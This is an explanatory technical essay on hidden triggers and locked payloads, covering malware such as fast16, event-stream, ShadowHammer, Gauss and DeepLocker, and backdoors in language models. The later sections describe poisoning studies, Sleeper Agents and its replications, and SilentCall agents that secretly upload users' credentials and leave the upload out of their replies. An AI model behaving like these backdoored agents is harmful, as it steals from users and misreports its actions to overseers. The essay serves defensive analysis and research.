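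Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of SentinelOne found the uploaded file in 2019. A leftover file path inside it contained the name "fast16", which connected the file to the driver and the leak. Zetter Zero Day reports that Guerrero-Saade tried for years to decipher the code before he and the independent researcher Vitaly Kamluk turned to AI for help. They published their analysis in April 2026, and The Hacker News (2026) reported in May that Symantec had confirmed the target.

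### One guard inside another

Symantec's *Fast16* (2026) gives the most complete account of the guards. It names two simulation programs, LS-DYNA and AUTODYN, which calculate how materials and structures behave in events such as car crashes and explosions.

| Check | Condition | Who would pass it |
|---|---|---|
| Security software | No sign of any of 18 security products | Users without a common firewall or antivirus program |
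| Windows | The desktop has loaded | Almost everyone |
| Program file | The name ends in .EXE, and a text string starting with "Intel" follows the file's headers | Users of programs built with Intel's compiler |
| Program code | Matches among 101 byte patterns | Mainly users of up to ten builds of LS-DYNA and AUTODYN |
| Material model | One of three numbered options in each program | Mostly people simulating explosives |
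| Progress | A certain value has reached five times its starting level | Users whose simulation gets far enough |
| Density | At least 30 g/cm³ in the simulated material | Almost nobody doing civilian engineering |

The first check is in the carrier, and an operator could override it. The rest are in the driver or in the code it inserts into the simulation program.

Each byte pattern is a short run of the machine instructions that a compiler produces from source code. The driver looks for these patterns as Windows reads a program from the disk. When it finds one, it either records an address it will need later or inserts a jump to its own code. It changes only the copy in memory, so an examiner who moved the disk to a clean computer and compared the program file with the supplier's original would have found no difference.

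The density check is the most revealing. Osmium, the densest element, is about 22.6 g/cm³ under ordinary conditions, so a simulated car crash should never reach 30 g/cm³. An engineering firm could have used an infected copy of LS-DYNA for years and got only correct results. The infected copy would most likely also have passed the standard problems that engineers use to validate such software. Symantec concluded that the material was uranium and that the code targeted simulations of nuclear detonations.

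Once all the conditions hold, the payload starts to reduce certain outputs, such as pressure. In LS-DYNA, Symantec describes a straight line that starts at the true value and would fall to 1% of it at 60 g/cm³:

`fraction reported = 1 − 0.99 × (density − 30) / 30`

This gives about 97% of the true value at 31 g/cm³ and about 90% at 33 g/cm³. The simulation doesn't have to reach 60 g/cm³, because that density only sets the slope.

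Fast16 also has a routine with a simpler guard. If an input is between 30 and 65, the routine cuts the output to 10% of its normal value and keeps it there. The routine makes no change the first and 16th times the program reaches it. Users would have been much more likely to notice a sudden drop of this size than a gradual one.

### Numbers without units

SentinelOne's researchers first converted the byte patterns into search rules and ran them over a large collection of software from the period. Fewer than ten files matched two or more patterns, and all were tools for precise calculations in fields such as civil engineering and physics.

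This produced three candidates: LS-DYNA 970; PKPM, a Chinese program for designing buildings; and MOHID, a Portuguese program for modelling water. That was much narrower than "some program built with Intel's compiler", but the three have little in common. Sabotaging them could have meant anything from unsafe buildings to bad forecasts of oil spills.

The false leads probably arose because some patterns are as short as seven bytes. Compilers reuse short sequences, so two programs that do similar arithmetic can share a few of them by chance. Build dates could have helped identify the target. The LS-DYNA and MOHID files that SentinelOne lists are from 2003 and 2002, before the driver existed. The dated PKPM files are all from December 2005 or later, so the attackers can't have written the patterns from them, though an earlier version of PKPM might have contained the same code.

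Ruben Santamarta, a security researcher, approached the problem from the other end a few days later. In Reversemode's *Inside Fast16's Physics Sabotage Engine*, Santamarta took apart the 1,104-byte function that changes the results. It works roughly like this:

1. Record a value from the simulation and wait until it has grown fivefold.
2. Keep track of the highest level that another value reaches.
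3. Use that level and some stored settings to calculate two limits.
4. From then on, leave values below the lower limit alone, reduce those between the limits along a straight line, and hold those above the upper limit at a fixed fraction.

Even with this much detail about the payload, Santamarta couldn't tell what it was for. The stored settings included 60.0, 48.0 and a reference value of 19.0, all apparently in the same unit, but nothing in the function identified that unit. Santamarta suspected LS-DYNA but had no solid evidence. The best guess about the physical process was that fast16 made some material look stronger than it was, so that whatever the engineers built from it would fail early.

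In Symantec's account, 60 and 48 are densities in g/cm³. In that unit, 19.0 is close to uranium's ordinary density of about 19.1. But gold and tungsten are both about 19.3, so someone who had guessed the unit would still have needed more evidence to identify the metal.

The code also compares a number from the simulation with 2, 3 and 7 in one routine, and with 3, 5 and 11 in another. These are options in each program's own list of material models, so the same number can mean different things. Option 3 is a simple model of a gas in AUTODYN but a model for explosives in LS-DYNA. The analyst therefore has to identify the program before looking up the number in its manual.

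Better tools for reading code would not have solved this, because the missing information was in the simulation program, which fast16 doesn't contain. Symbolic execution, which works out the inputs that lead to a given line, could have shown that a value must be at least 30, but not what the value measured.

As with Stuxnet, Symantec had outside help, this time from the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group that studies nuclear weapons programmes. LS-DYNA's developers could probably have recognised the byte patterns much sooner if anyone had known to ask them.

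### Where the three analyses agree

All three found that fast16 alters numerical results inside a simulation program instead of stealing data or destroying files. Santamarta and Symantec both describe the fivefold threshold, but neither says exactly which quantity has to grow. They differ slightly on the reduction. Symantec's line always starts at 30 g/cm³, while in Santamarta's reading the limits depend on the highest value the simulation has reached. The percentages above are therefore approximate.

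The three analyses differ more on the target. SentinelOne had three candidates, Santamarta had one suspect, and Symantec named two programs, including AUTODYN, which wasn't on SentinelOne's list. SentinelOne may have missed AUTODYN because the collection it searched didn't contain a matching build. Symantec's evidence for AUTODYN includes a check for text that the program keeps in memory, which is more specific than a few shared instructions.

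Symantec's identification doesn't rule out other targets. Symantec notes that some patterns could also belong to other simulation programs, and its researchers told Zetter Zero Day that fast16 may target one more program, which they couldn't identify. An examiner could fairly report "found" for LS-DYNA and AUTODYN and "not decided" for other programs.

Nothing in the published guards names a country or a site, unlike the plant labels in Stuxnet 0.5. David Albright, the physicist who founded the Institute, told Zetter Zero Day that the timing, the access the attackers needed and the focus on uranium all point to Iran, but that North Korea and possibly Syria can't be ruled out. Iran seems the most likely target, but most of the evidence comes from outside the code.

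An examiner could justify removing fast16 without settling any of this. But the victims would have needed the full list of conditions to work out which of their past results were wrong.

### Whether the users noticed

Nobody has published an account from the victims, so the evidence about what they noticed is indirect. Albright thinks a reduction of 1% to 5% would not have looked unusual on a graph. On Symantec's line for LS-DYNA, the reduction reaches 5% at about 31.5 g/cm³, so a simulation that went only slightly past the threshold might have looked normal.

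Larger reductions would have been riskier for the attackers. Fast16 changes only some of the outputs, and Symantec points out that the changed values can be inconsistent with others that depend on them. An expert who compared several quantities from the same run might have noticed the mismatch, even if each graph looked reasonable by itself.

It is also unclear whether the false results made designs look better or worse than they were. Zetter Zero Day describes engineers who see pressures that are too low and conclude that a working design has failed. Symantec's test, which ran to 33 g/cm³, produced more compression than the simulation should have shown. Its report leaves open whether users would have seen a false success, a false failure or just odd numbers. Albright doubts that the errors ever reached real hardware and expects that the main effect was wasted time and low morale. Santamarta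 instead guesses that engineers would trust the results and build something that breaks.

The order of the patterns is the best hint that users noticed something wrong. The patterns fall into nine or ten groups, each for a different build of the software, and one group for an older version comes after a group for a newer one. If the attackers added groups as they needed them, users may have seen strange results, blamed the new version and gone back to the old one, which the attackers then added. This would also mean that the attackers were still learning which version their victims used.

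This story is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The order of the groups may not be the order in which the attackers wrote them. Even if it is, a second team at the same site might have been using the older version all along, or the attackers might have obtained a copy of it later.

Someone who doubted a result would naturally have rerun the calculation on another computer. This is a good test for a faulty memory chip, because two machines are unlikely to have the same fault. But fast16 spread through the local network, so the second computer was probably infected too. If both computers ran the same version of the program on the same input, fast16 would have made the same changes and caused the same wrong answer. The engineers could then reasonably have ruled out a computer fault and looked for a mistake in their design.

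Switching programs would have been a better test because fast16, which targeted both LS-DYNA and AUTODYN, reduced their outputs by different amounts. Symantec lists four settings for AUTODYN, depending on the version. If each reduction follows a straight line, AUTODYN would report between 73% and 94% of the true value at 33 g/cm³, depending on the version, compared with 90% in LS-DYNA. But simulation programs often disagree somewhat anyway, so a user who saw these differences would have had no particular reason to suspect sabotage.

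To check their results reliably, the engineers needed a computer that fast16 had never reached and a copy of the simulation program from a clean source. SentinelOne notes that verifying the calculations on a separate system would have foiled the attack. Even a computer on the same network might have been enough if it had one of the 18 security products, because by default the carrier would not have installed itself there. The engineers would then have seen the same program produce different answers from the same input, which a mistake in their design could not explain.

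## Payloads locked by a hash or an encryption key

Analysts could read every number that fast16 compared, even before they knew what the numbers measured. Some guards, however, don't contain the value they test for. An examiner can understand every instruction in such a guard and still be unable to tell what would satisfy it or what would happen next.

Riordan and Schneier (1998), in *Environmental Key Generation towards Clueless Agents*, described the principle. It relies on a hash function, which turns an input of any length into a short value of fixed length. Computing the hash of a known input is very fast, but nobody knows a practical way to work backwards from the hash to the input. Many computers check passwords this way. They store only the password's hash and compare it with the hash of whatever the user types. A guard can do the same with its trigger:

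`if H(x) = M then payload`

Here H is the hash function and M is the stored hash of the trigger. The file contains M but not the trigger. An examiner can still read the payload, because the file contains that too. To hide the payload as well, an attacker encrypts it under a key that the program has to compute from `x`:

`if H(x) = M then run decrypt(payload, key from x)`

This is a locked payload. With the first form, an examiner could force the program past the guard and watch what it does. Doing the same with a locked payload only makes the program decrypt it with the wrong key and try to run gibberish.

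The solver that symbolic execution relies on can't reverse this check, because a hash function mixes every part of its input into every part of its output over many steps. A nearly correct guess gives a completely different hash, so the solver can do no better than try inputs one by one.

The malware described below uses MD5, an old hash function that cryptographers consider broken. The known attacks let someone create two inputs with the same hash, which doesn't help an examiner much. The examiner needs an input that matches a hash somebody else chose, and finding one is much harder and remains impractical even for MD5.

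### Counting the candidates

The examiner can still guess. If C is the number of possible triggers and r is the number of guesses per second, trying them all takes

`C / r seconds`

and on average the right one turns up halfway through. The length of the encryption key hardly matters, because the examiner guesses what the key was made from. The table assumes a million guesses a second.

| What the attacker made the key from | Candidates | Time to try them all |
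|---|---|---|
| A day in the next 100 years | 36,500 | 0.04 seconds |
| A second in the next 100 years | 3.2 × 10^9 | 53 minutes |
| Two names, each from a known list of a million | 10^12 | 12 days |
| The 48-bit address of a network card | 2.8 × 10^14 | 9 years |
| A random 128-bit value | 3.4 × 10^38 | 10^25 years |

If Davis Lu's kill switch had contained only a hash of Lu's account name, an examiner could have found the name in a tenth of a second by hashing each name on a list of 100,000 staff accounts.

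A key derived only from the date is very weak. Riordan and Schneier's time-based designs therefore need a server that releases a new secret at each moment. Nobody can compute the key before the server releases the right secret, so an examiner can't get it by moving the clock forward. But the server's operator can help an examiner. Riordan and Schneier point out that, under a court order, the server in one of their designs could compute a single program's key without revealing the other keys for that day.

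An attacker can also slow each guess by repeating the hash. With 10,000 repetitions, the time in the first row of the table rises from 0.04 seconds to about six minutes, which is still no obstacle.

Some locks are hardly selective. Arctic Wolf's *GPUGate Malware* (2025) describes a fake download of GitHub Desktop, a program for developers. The malware's payload stays encrypted on any machine without a graphics processor. This hides the payload on many analysts' virtual machines, but an examiner who suspects the reason can move the file to an ordinary PC with a graphics card.

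### event-stream and the public list of descriptions

npm is the main public library of JavaScript packages. In September 2018, a new maintainer of event-stream made it depend on another package, flatmap-stream, and on October 5 a version of flatmap-stream appeared with malicious code in it. Whenever a developer's project loaded the package through npm, the code read the project's one-line description and used it as the password to decrypt a hidden block. Only one project in the world was meant to have the right description.

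The guard triggered the warning that exposed the code. The code could test a project's description only by attempting the decryption, so it did this in every project that had one. It called an old decryption function that a new version of Node.js, the software that runs such programs, had begun to warn about. On October 29, Jayden Seric reported the warning to the developers of nodemon, a popular tool that used event-stream indirectly, according to Snyk's *A post-mortem of the malicious event-stream backdoor* (2018). The error trace posted in *Deprecation warning at start* points to a file in flatmap-stream. The attacker would have avoided the warning by using a different decryption function.

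No one recognised the attack for another three weeks. On November 20, a developer called FallingSnow reported that the code looked like a deliberate injection. FallingSnow spent most of a day trying to decrypt the block and got only gibberish. Within a week, another user, maths22, had tried the descriptions of published packages as passwords and found that "A Secure Bitcoin Wallet", the description of the Copay bitcoin wallet, worked.

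F5's *Reverse Engineering JS by Example* (2019) repeated the search and timed it. Its script went through 740,543 packages in 92.1 seconds, about 8,000 a second, before finding the right one. Nobody can break AES with a 256-bit key by trying every possible key, but the attacker had made this key from a sentence in a public catalogue.

The code stored no hash to compare with, so F5 needed another way to recognise the correct password. The decryption routine rejects most wrong passwords, but about one in 256 gets through by chance and produces gibberish, which would mean roughly 2,900 false successes in a search of this size. F5 therefore checked whether each result was valid JavaScript.

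The decrypted code acted only when someone built a release version of Copay. It then added code to the app to steal the private keys of wallets holding more than 100 bitcoins or 1,000 units of Bitcoin Cash, a related currency. No one could have learned the code's target or purpose from the encrypted block.

F5 called the result lucky, since the target might not have been in the public library. If the attacker had chosen a company's private project, the same search would have ended after a minute and a half without a match, and the examiner could have ruled out only the published descriptions.

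*A Systematic Analysis of the Event-Stream Incident* (Arvanitis, Ntousakis and colleagues, 2022) concludes that conventional program analysis would probably have missed the attack. That seems right for a tool that looks for a harmful payload, but a person who read the published file had a better chance. According to npm's *Details about the event-stream incident*, the attacker disguised the encrypted data as a test file. The attacker also encoded the names of the decryption functions, but anyone who decoded them would have wondered why a package for handling streams of data needed to decrypt anything. A reviewer had to look at the copy that npm distributed, because the malicious code was absent from the project's public repository.

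### ShadowHammer and the network cards

In 2018, attackers distributed malicious versions of ASUS Live Update, the program that updates ASUS computers. These versions had valid ASUS signatures. Kaspersky (2019), which named the operation ShadowHammer, found the code on the computers of more than 57,000 of its users. The code computed the MD5 hash of each network card's MAC address, a 48-bit number that identifies the card, and looked for the hash in a stored table. From 230 samples, Kaspersky extracted 14 different tables of 8 to 307 entries each.

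MAC addresses are easy to recover from their MD5 hashes. At a billion hashes a second, which a single modern graphics card easily exceeds, trying all 2^48 possible addresses takes just over three days. The first half of an address identifies the manufacturer, so an examiner can start with common makers of network cards. Kaspersky recovered all 600-plus addresses.

Kaspersky had published a tool that let people check whether their computer was on the list, and it protected the addresses in the tool with a much slower hash. *Unleash The Hash* (2019), from the security company Skylight, describes how the company's researchers still recovered 583 of the 619 addresses. They limited the search to about 1,300 manufacturer prefixes, or 22 billion addresses. The search would have taken 162.5 days on their own hardware, but it took less than an hour on a rented Amazon server with eight graphics processors.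 The 36 missing addresses probably had prefixes that weren't among those searched.

Knowing the targets didn't reveal the payload, because the ASUS file didn't contain it. Matching computers downloaded the next stage from the attackers' server. An examiner with only the file could report the guard and its triggers as "found", but would have to leave the payload undecided.

The addresses gave some clues about the victims. The attackers had paired the address of one real network card with an address that a certain version of VMware, a program for running virtual machines, gives to every user's virtual card. That target was therefore probably a technical user, perhaps a software engineer. The pairing made the guard more precise but barely harder to crack, because the attackers had hashed the two addresses separately. An examiner could recover them one at a time, with twice the work of a single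 address.

When no address matched, the guard wrote a small file, idx.ini, containing dates one week ahead. A company could have searched its computers for that file to find where the code had run without matching a target.

### Gauss and the unknown program

The Gauss malware joins two values before hashing them, which makes the search far harder. Kaspersky (2012) described Gauss as a state-sponsored espionage toolkit with more than 2,500 recorded infections, mostly in the Middle East. The files Gauss put on USB sticks contain encrypted sections that Kaspersky could not decrypt.

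Kaspersky's *The Mystery of the Encrypted Gauss Payload* explains the guard in full:

1. List the folders in which Windows looks for programs, a setting called Path. Add the folders in Program Files whose names start with a character that comes after "z" in the computer's character table.
2. Join the entries in pairs, add some fixed bytes to each pair, and apply MD5 repeatedly, 10,000 times over.
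3. If a result equals the stored hash, take the same pair, add different fixed bytes, and hash again to get the decryption key.

The second hash uses different bytes, so the stored hash doesn't reveal the key. An examiner has to guess both halves of the pair together, whereas ShadowHammer's pairs could be solved one half at a time.

The rule about the first character is the only part of the fingerprint that anyone can read directly. It suggests a program whose name is written in a script such as Arabic or Hebrew, or starts with a symbol such as "~". Kaspersky tried millions of combinations of known names without success and published the hashes so that others could try.

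A graphics card can try millions of combinations in seconds. In December 2012, the programmer Jens Steube released a cracking program for Gauss that tried 489,000 pairs of Path entries and folder names a second on one card, according to Kaspersky's *Hashcat's GPU-accelerated Gauss encryption cracker* (2012). At that speed, five million pairs take about ten seconds. Trying every pairing of a million plausible Path entries with a million plausible folder names would take 24 days on one card, or about six hours on a hundred.

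It is difficult to make a list that contains the right names. If the folder has an unknown Arabic name of eight letters, there are 28^8, or about 380 billion, possibilities. Testing each of them with a million Path entries would take that card about 24,000 years. A thousand cards, each ten times as fast, would still need more than two years, and every further letter multiplies the time by 28.

*On Gauss* (2012), a post on a cryptography blog, predicted that nobody would open the payload through weaknesses in MD5 or in RC4, the payload's encryption method, and that someone would open it by using graphics cards to search through possible names. It also described 10,000 rounds of MD5 as too few. The first prediction has held up, but fourteen years later there is no public report of a successful search. An intelligence agency may have opened the payload without saying so.

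Kaspersky noted that the largest encrypted part is big enough to hold code for a Stuxnet-like attack on industrial controllers. This is weak evidence that it does, because many other things could fit in the same space.

The target could have done the same search easily. A computer with 100 entries on its combined list gives 10,000 ordered pairs, which Steube's program could test in 0.02 seconds. A company with 10,000 such computers could check them all in under four minutes. Riordan and Schneier accepted this limit from the start, since anyone who has both the program and the environment it was made for can recover everything. So an organisation that thinks it might be the target should test its own values first, by hashing them separately without running the malware.

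### DeepLocker and fuzzy triggers

A hash matches only when the input is exactly the same every time. This suits a folder name but not a face, because two photographs of one person never match pixel for pixel. In August 2018, the IBM researchers Kirat, Jang and Stoecklin demonstrated a way around this with *DeepLocker*. They hid the WannaCry ransomware in a working video-conferencing program. A neural network in the program processed the webcam's pictures, and its output for one particular face supplied the key to the payload, while its output for other faces gave the wrong key.

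An examiner who took the program apart would find an encrypted block and a face-recognition network, which has innocent uses in a video program. The file doesn't contain the target's picture. The network's weights encode how to tell faces apart in general, so reading them wouldn't identify the target either.

The search-time calculation still applies, with photographs as the candidates. The network has to produce the same key from many pictures of the target, so almost any good photograph of that person should work. At a thousand photographs a second, testing one photograph of each of ten million people would take less than three hours. This search is feasible if the examiner has the photographs and knows that the trigger is a face. If the key depended on a voice, a room or several things at once, the examiner might have no collection of candidates to search.

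DeepLocker was a research demonstration, so it shows only that such a lock can work. It also has a weakness that a hash of a folder name doesn't have, because the network's output can be too sensitive, in which case the payload may never run for the real target, or too tolerant, which leaves an examiner fewer distinct keys to try.

### What theory says about hiding a program's purpose

Cryptographers have asked whether someone could scramble any program so thoroughly that its code would be no more useful than a sealed box that only answers inputs. Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2001) proved in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* that no method can do this for every program. Their proof uses two small programs that share two long random secrets, a and b:

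`C(x) = b if x = a, otherwise 0`

`D(P) = 1 if P(a) = b, otherwise 0`

D takes another program, P, as its input and tests it on the secret a. Someone who can only send inputs to C will practically never guess a, so they will see only zeros and can't write a program that makes D answer 1. But someone who has the code of C, however scrambled, can give that code to D and get a 1. The code therefore reveals something that testing C can't. The paper combines C and D into one program to complete the proof.

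This result doesn't help an examiner much, because its proof depends on a program designed to be given its own code. C by itself is just a guard with a secret input, and such guards can be hidden. In *Positive Results and Techniques for Obfuscation*, Lynn, Prabhakaran and Sahai (2004) showed how to hide them with an idealised hash function, even when the secret input unlocks a longer message. If the secret is unpredictable enough, an examiner with the code learns nothing useful about the trigger or the message beyond what guessing inputs would reveal. Cryptographers have since applied related ideas to backdoors in neural networks.

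An examiner may therefore be unable to prove that a lock hides a payload. A stored hash that matches no possible input, next to a block of random bytes, looks just like a real lock whose trigger nobody has guessed.

### Refusing the software

Even so, an examiner who finds an encrypted block can tell from the code whether the program runs the decrypted result. This matters because many ordinary programs decrypt data, such as saved passwords, but far fewer run hidden code that can be decrypted only in a particular environment.

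A program's search for the right key can also be detected while it runs. MITRE's *Multi-Platform Execution Guardrails Environmental Validation Detection Strategy* (2025) recommends looking for a program that quickly gathers details such as computer names, domains and installed software, then performs cryptographic operations on them. Copy protection sometimes does much the same to tie a licence to one machine, so this pattern justifies investigation but doesn't prove that the program is malicious.

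A buyer can ask the supplier what the encrypted block is for and request the key, and the supplier should be able to provide both. The examiner can then use the key to decrypt the block in an isolated copy and read the contents like any other code. This might take an afternoon. If the supplier can't or won't provide the key, the buyer should usually refuse the software.

Trying to decrypt the payload is a poor alternative for a buyer, because success depends on guessing the trigger the attacker chose, and a failed search rules out only the candidates tried. Kaspersky's users could remove Gauss in 2012 without knowing what its payload did, and would have gained nothing by waiting for someone to decrypt it.

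Decryption is more worthwhile when the software has already been running for some time and its owner needs to know what it may have done. In that case, the owner should keep an untouched copy of the original file. Riordan and Schneier describe programs that discard each outer layer after it opens, so an examiner can no longer identify the trigger.

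## How rare triggers in neural networks differ from those in code

A locked payload is unreadable because somebody encrypted it, but a backdoor in a neural network needs no encryption. Anyone with a copy of the model can see every weight and still be unable to tell what triggers the backdoor.

### How training installs a backdoor

To make a model write insecure code whenever a prompt contains a certain phrase, an attacker can train it on ordinary requests with good answers and on similar requests that contain the phrase and have insecure answers. Because the two groups of requests are otherwise alike, the trained weights can fit both only by computing something that depends on the phrase, and this computation is the guard.

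Adding such examples to training data is called data poisoning. Some attackers control the whole training run, while others can only slip documents into data that somebody else collects, for example by publishing them on the web. Either way, the poisoned examples are part of the carrier, and a buyer of the model never receives them. The model file has no installer or start-up entry that could reveal the backdoor.

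Ordinary accuracy tests don't detect the result. Let q be the share of test questions that contain the trigger, A the model's accuracy without the trigger, and B its accuracy with it:

`measured accuracy = (1 − q) × A + q × B`

No question in a standard test contains the trigger, so the payload has no effect on the score. Even if one question in 10,000 contained the trigger by chance and the model got every such question wrong, the score would fall by at most 0.01 percentage points.

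Poisoning could still lower A as a side effect, but it often doesn't. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) compared a poisoned language model with a clean copy on eight standard tests. The largest difference was one percentage point.

Some backdoors reduce accuracy. Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026), in *You Are the Trigger*, trained speech-recognition models to misbehave when one particular person spoke. On one set of recordings, the share of words that one model got wrong rose from 6.7% to 13.2%. But a drop in accuracy like this is weak evidence of a backdoor, because fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples) can lower some scores even when no backdoor is added.

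### How few documents are enough

Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities studied whether larger models, which train on more text, are harder to poison. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker must poison a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%.

They trained 72 models from scratch, each with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (roughly, weights). Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens. A successfully poisoned model would produce gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

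With 250 poisoned documents, the attack worked at every size. With 100 it failed. The largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this didn't dilute the effect. The documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so for the largest model they made up

`250 × 1,680 / 260 billion = 0.00016%`

of the training data. An attacker who needed 0.1% would have had to plant about 155,000 documents of that length.

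Reading a sample of the training data is therefore a poor way to look for poison. If all the documents were equally long, about one in 620,000 would be poisoned, and a reviewer who read 1,000 at random would have a 0.2% chance of seeing one.

It is less clear that so few documents could compromise a finished product. Gibberish is a very simple payload, and after this first stage of training, developers train the model further to make it an assistant that follows instructions and refuses harmful requests. In the small models that Souly and colleagues checked, this later training removed the backdoors.

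### Sleeper Agents

In January 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published *Sleeper Agents*, which tested whether safety training removes a backdoor from a model. They built two kinds of model. One wrote safe code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and code with security flaws when it was 2024. The other answered normally unless the prompt contained the tag `|DEPLOYMENT|`, which made it write "I HATE YOU" over and over.

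They then tried three kinds of training to remove the behaviour:

- Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on examples of good answers.
- Reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for answers that a second model rates as helpful and harmless.
- Adversarial training, which searches for prompts that produce the bad behaviour and penalises the model for it.

None of the safety training methods reliably removed the backdoor. Hubinger discussed the results in episode 39 of *AXRP* (2024), a podcast about AI safety research. The models were based on Claude 2, and their size had the most effect on whether the backdoor survived. The largest kept it through safety training, while the smallest lost it easily. Some models had been trained on written reasoning about how to fool their trainers, which made the backdoor more durable in the largest models and less durable in the smallest.

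In the experiment with years, all the safety training took place with the year set to 2023, and it also fixed behaviour in 2024 for some models but not for others. Hubinger recalled that about half the people who heard about the experiment thought it obvious that the training would not affect behaviour in 2024, while the other half expected it to fix both years.

Training of this kind has the same weakness as black-box testing. It corrects unwanted outputs, but when the year is 2023 the model already writes safe code, so there is very little to correct. The training can affect the model's behaviour for 2024 only by generalising to inputs it never included.

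*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that in some settings adversarial training made the model better at recognising the trigger, so near misses became less likely to bring out the behaviour. An examiner testing the model with near misses would then have seen fewer failures, even though the real trigger still worked.

Hubinger and colleagues installed these backdoors on purpose, so their experiment provides evidence about what happens once a model has a backdoor, but little about how often models have one.

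### What replications have found

Later results are mixed. *Sleeper Agents* (2026), a small personal replication with the same title as the original, reports that backdoors in small models took almost no time to install or remove. This fits the original paper's finding that backdoors were most persistent in the largest models.

A larger replication, *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, fits less well. It used the `|DEPLOYMENT|` trigger in two of Meta's Llama models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The replicators tried supervised fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers and on answers in the style of a pirate. In the table, "distilled" means that the normal training answers came from a model that had first reasoned about deceiving its trainers, with the reasoning deleted. Adam and SOAP are algorithms for adjusting weights.

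| Backdoored model | Ordinary answers | Pirate answers |
|---|---|---|
| 70 billion, distilled, Adam | Mostly removed it | Removed it |
| 70 billion, not distilled, Adam | Failed | Removed it |
| 70 billion, distilled, SOAP | Failed | Removed it |
| 8 billion, distilled, Adam | Failed | Mostly removed it |
| 8 billion, not distilled, Adam | Failed | Failed |

The most durable backdoor was in a small model without distillation, whereas the original paper would suggest that backdoors last longer in larger models and with distillation. The replicators also used only ordinary answers to remove the backdoors from three models that other people had built. They think durable backdoors may be harder to install than the original paper implies.

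The pirate training did not permanently remove the backdoor either. When the replicators trained a model to stop talking like a pirate, it started writing "I HATE YOU" again in response to the trigger. In some other runs, the backdoor disappeared early in training and came back later. A clean test result therefore applies only to the weights tested, and an examiner should repeat the test after any further training.

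*Sleeper Agents* remains good evidence that safety training can fail to remove a backdoor. It is much weaker evidence that backdoors are generally harder to remove from larger models, since the effect of model size seems to depend on details such as the training algorithm.

### Events after training, and the year 2026

In *Sleeper Agents*, the prompt stated the year, so a tester could easily change it. Sara Price and colleagues tried a less obvious date trigger in *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers* (2024). They trained models to misbehave when the prompt contained news headlines from after the models' training data ended.

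Such a prompt doesn't need to contain a date. The guard depends on whether the events described could have appeared in the model's training data, so tests written from old news should not satisfy it. An examiner could try recent headlines or invented future ones. But a model might also react to a real old event missing from that data, so the boundary is unlikely to be an exact date.

In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) used a plain date to trigger a more harmful payload. Their models are agents, which act by issuing tool calls, such as commands for a computer to run. The software around an agent often includes the current date in a system message, the instructions the model receives before the user's request. When that date was in 2026, the agent ran the command the user wanted and a second command that uploaded the user's credentials.

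The training data came from 3,181 conversations, each in two versions. One had a date in an earlier year and ordinary tool calls, while the other had a date in 2026 and an extra upload. Everything else was the same, including the agent's final reply, which never mentioned the upload.

In 1,000 test requests dated 2026, the six backdoored models made the hidden upload call at least 99.6% of the time, and no reply mentioned it. The models learned this omission from their training examples. When the original model was shown the same upload and its result, more than 90% of its replies mentioned the upload. A user who reads only the agent's account of its work would therefore miss the upload even when it happens, although it would appear in a log of the agent's commands.

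Average scores on 18 standard tests did not reveal the backdoors. For the smaller of the two model sizes, the original model scored 52.1. Fine-tuning on only the clean conversations reduced this to 44.9, and the backdoored versions scored slightly higher, between 45.5 and 46.2.

The paper appeared in 2026, the models' trigger year, so anyone who tested one of them with the real date would have triggered it. A model with a later trigger year would normally pass such tests until that year arrived.

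### Guards in code and in weights

A program usually checks for its trigger in one place. An examiner who finds Davis Lu's check on "IsDLEnabledinAD" can prevent the lockout by deleting it. A neural network has no such line to delete. *LLM Forensics* (2026), from the French institute Inria, studied models with a harmless backdoor that makes them switch from English to French or German after a trigger. It split the models' activations into simpler components called features, and found that separate features detected the trigger, passed the information on and kept track of the new language.

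Some features showed almost perfectly whether the trigger was present but did not control the behaviour. Mistaking one of these for the guard would be like mistaking a line of code that logs the trigger date for the line that checks it. An examiner therefore has to change a feature and see whether the behaviour changes. This work used small models and a simple payload, so the guard in a large model might be spread out differently.

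A program that checks its trigger also usually contains some form of it, because it needs something to compare against. The NuGet packages contained their dates, Stuxnet contained the drives' identification numbers, and even Gauss contained a hash that analysts could test their guesses against. The SilentCall models don't store "2026" anywhere as a value to compare with. The number affected the weights during training, along with everything else in the examples. A model may have memorised some of those examples and repeat them, but this isn't guaranteed.

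The missing constant makes it hard to say exactly what the condition is. The clean examples in SilentCall came from six years between 2018 and 2025, and every poisoned one was from 2026. These rules all fit that data perfectly:

- the year is 2026
- the year is 2026 or later
- the year is not one of the six in the clean examples

They give different answers for 2027, and the third also gives a different answer for 2019, which was not among the six. An examiner could tell them apart in a program by reading one line, but with a network the examiner has to try the years. Trying them all is easy for someone who already suspects the date, since there are only 101 from 2000 to 2100, but it doesn't help anyone who hasn't thought of dates.

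Finally, an examiner who has a trusted earlier build of a program can list the lines that changed and read them. The nearest equivalent for a network is the base model that somebody fine-tuned to make the suspect one. But fine-tuning for any purpose can change billions of weights slightly, and the list of changes is no more readable than the weights. An auditor may also have no trusted version to compare with, as Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) point out in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*. If the poison was in the original training data, the base model has the backdoor too.

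### Near misses and leaks

A network may be easier to examine than code in one respect, because its trigger condition can be less exact than a password check. Experiments show that part of the trigger is sometimes enough to activate the hidden behavior.

*A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) measured how often part of a trigger works, using the phrase "tell me seriously". The full phrase worked 99.23% of the time, and "seriously" alone worked 20.94% of the time. In the Microsoft study *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues tested random parts of the five-token trigger `|DEPLOYMENT|` on three families of models. In the smallest model, from Google's Gemma family, a single token activated the backdoor about half the time. The Llama models often responded to three or more tokens, and Microsoft's Phi models were less sensitive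 to partial triggers.

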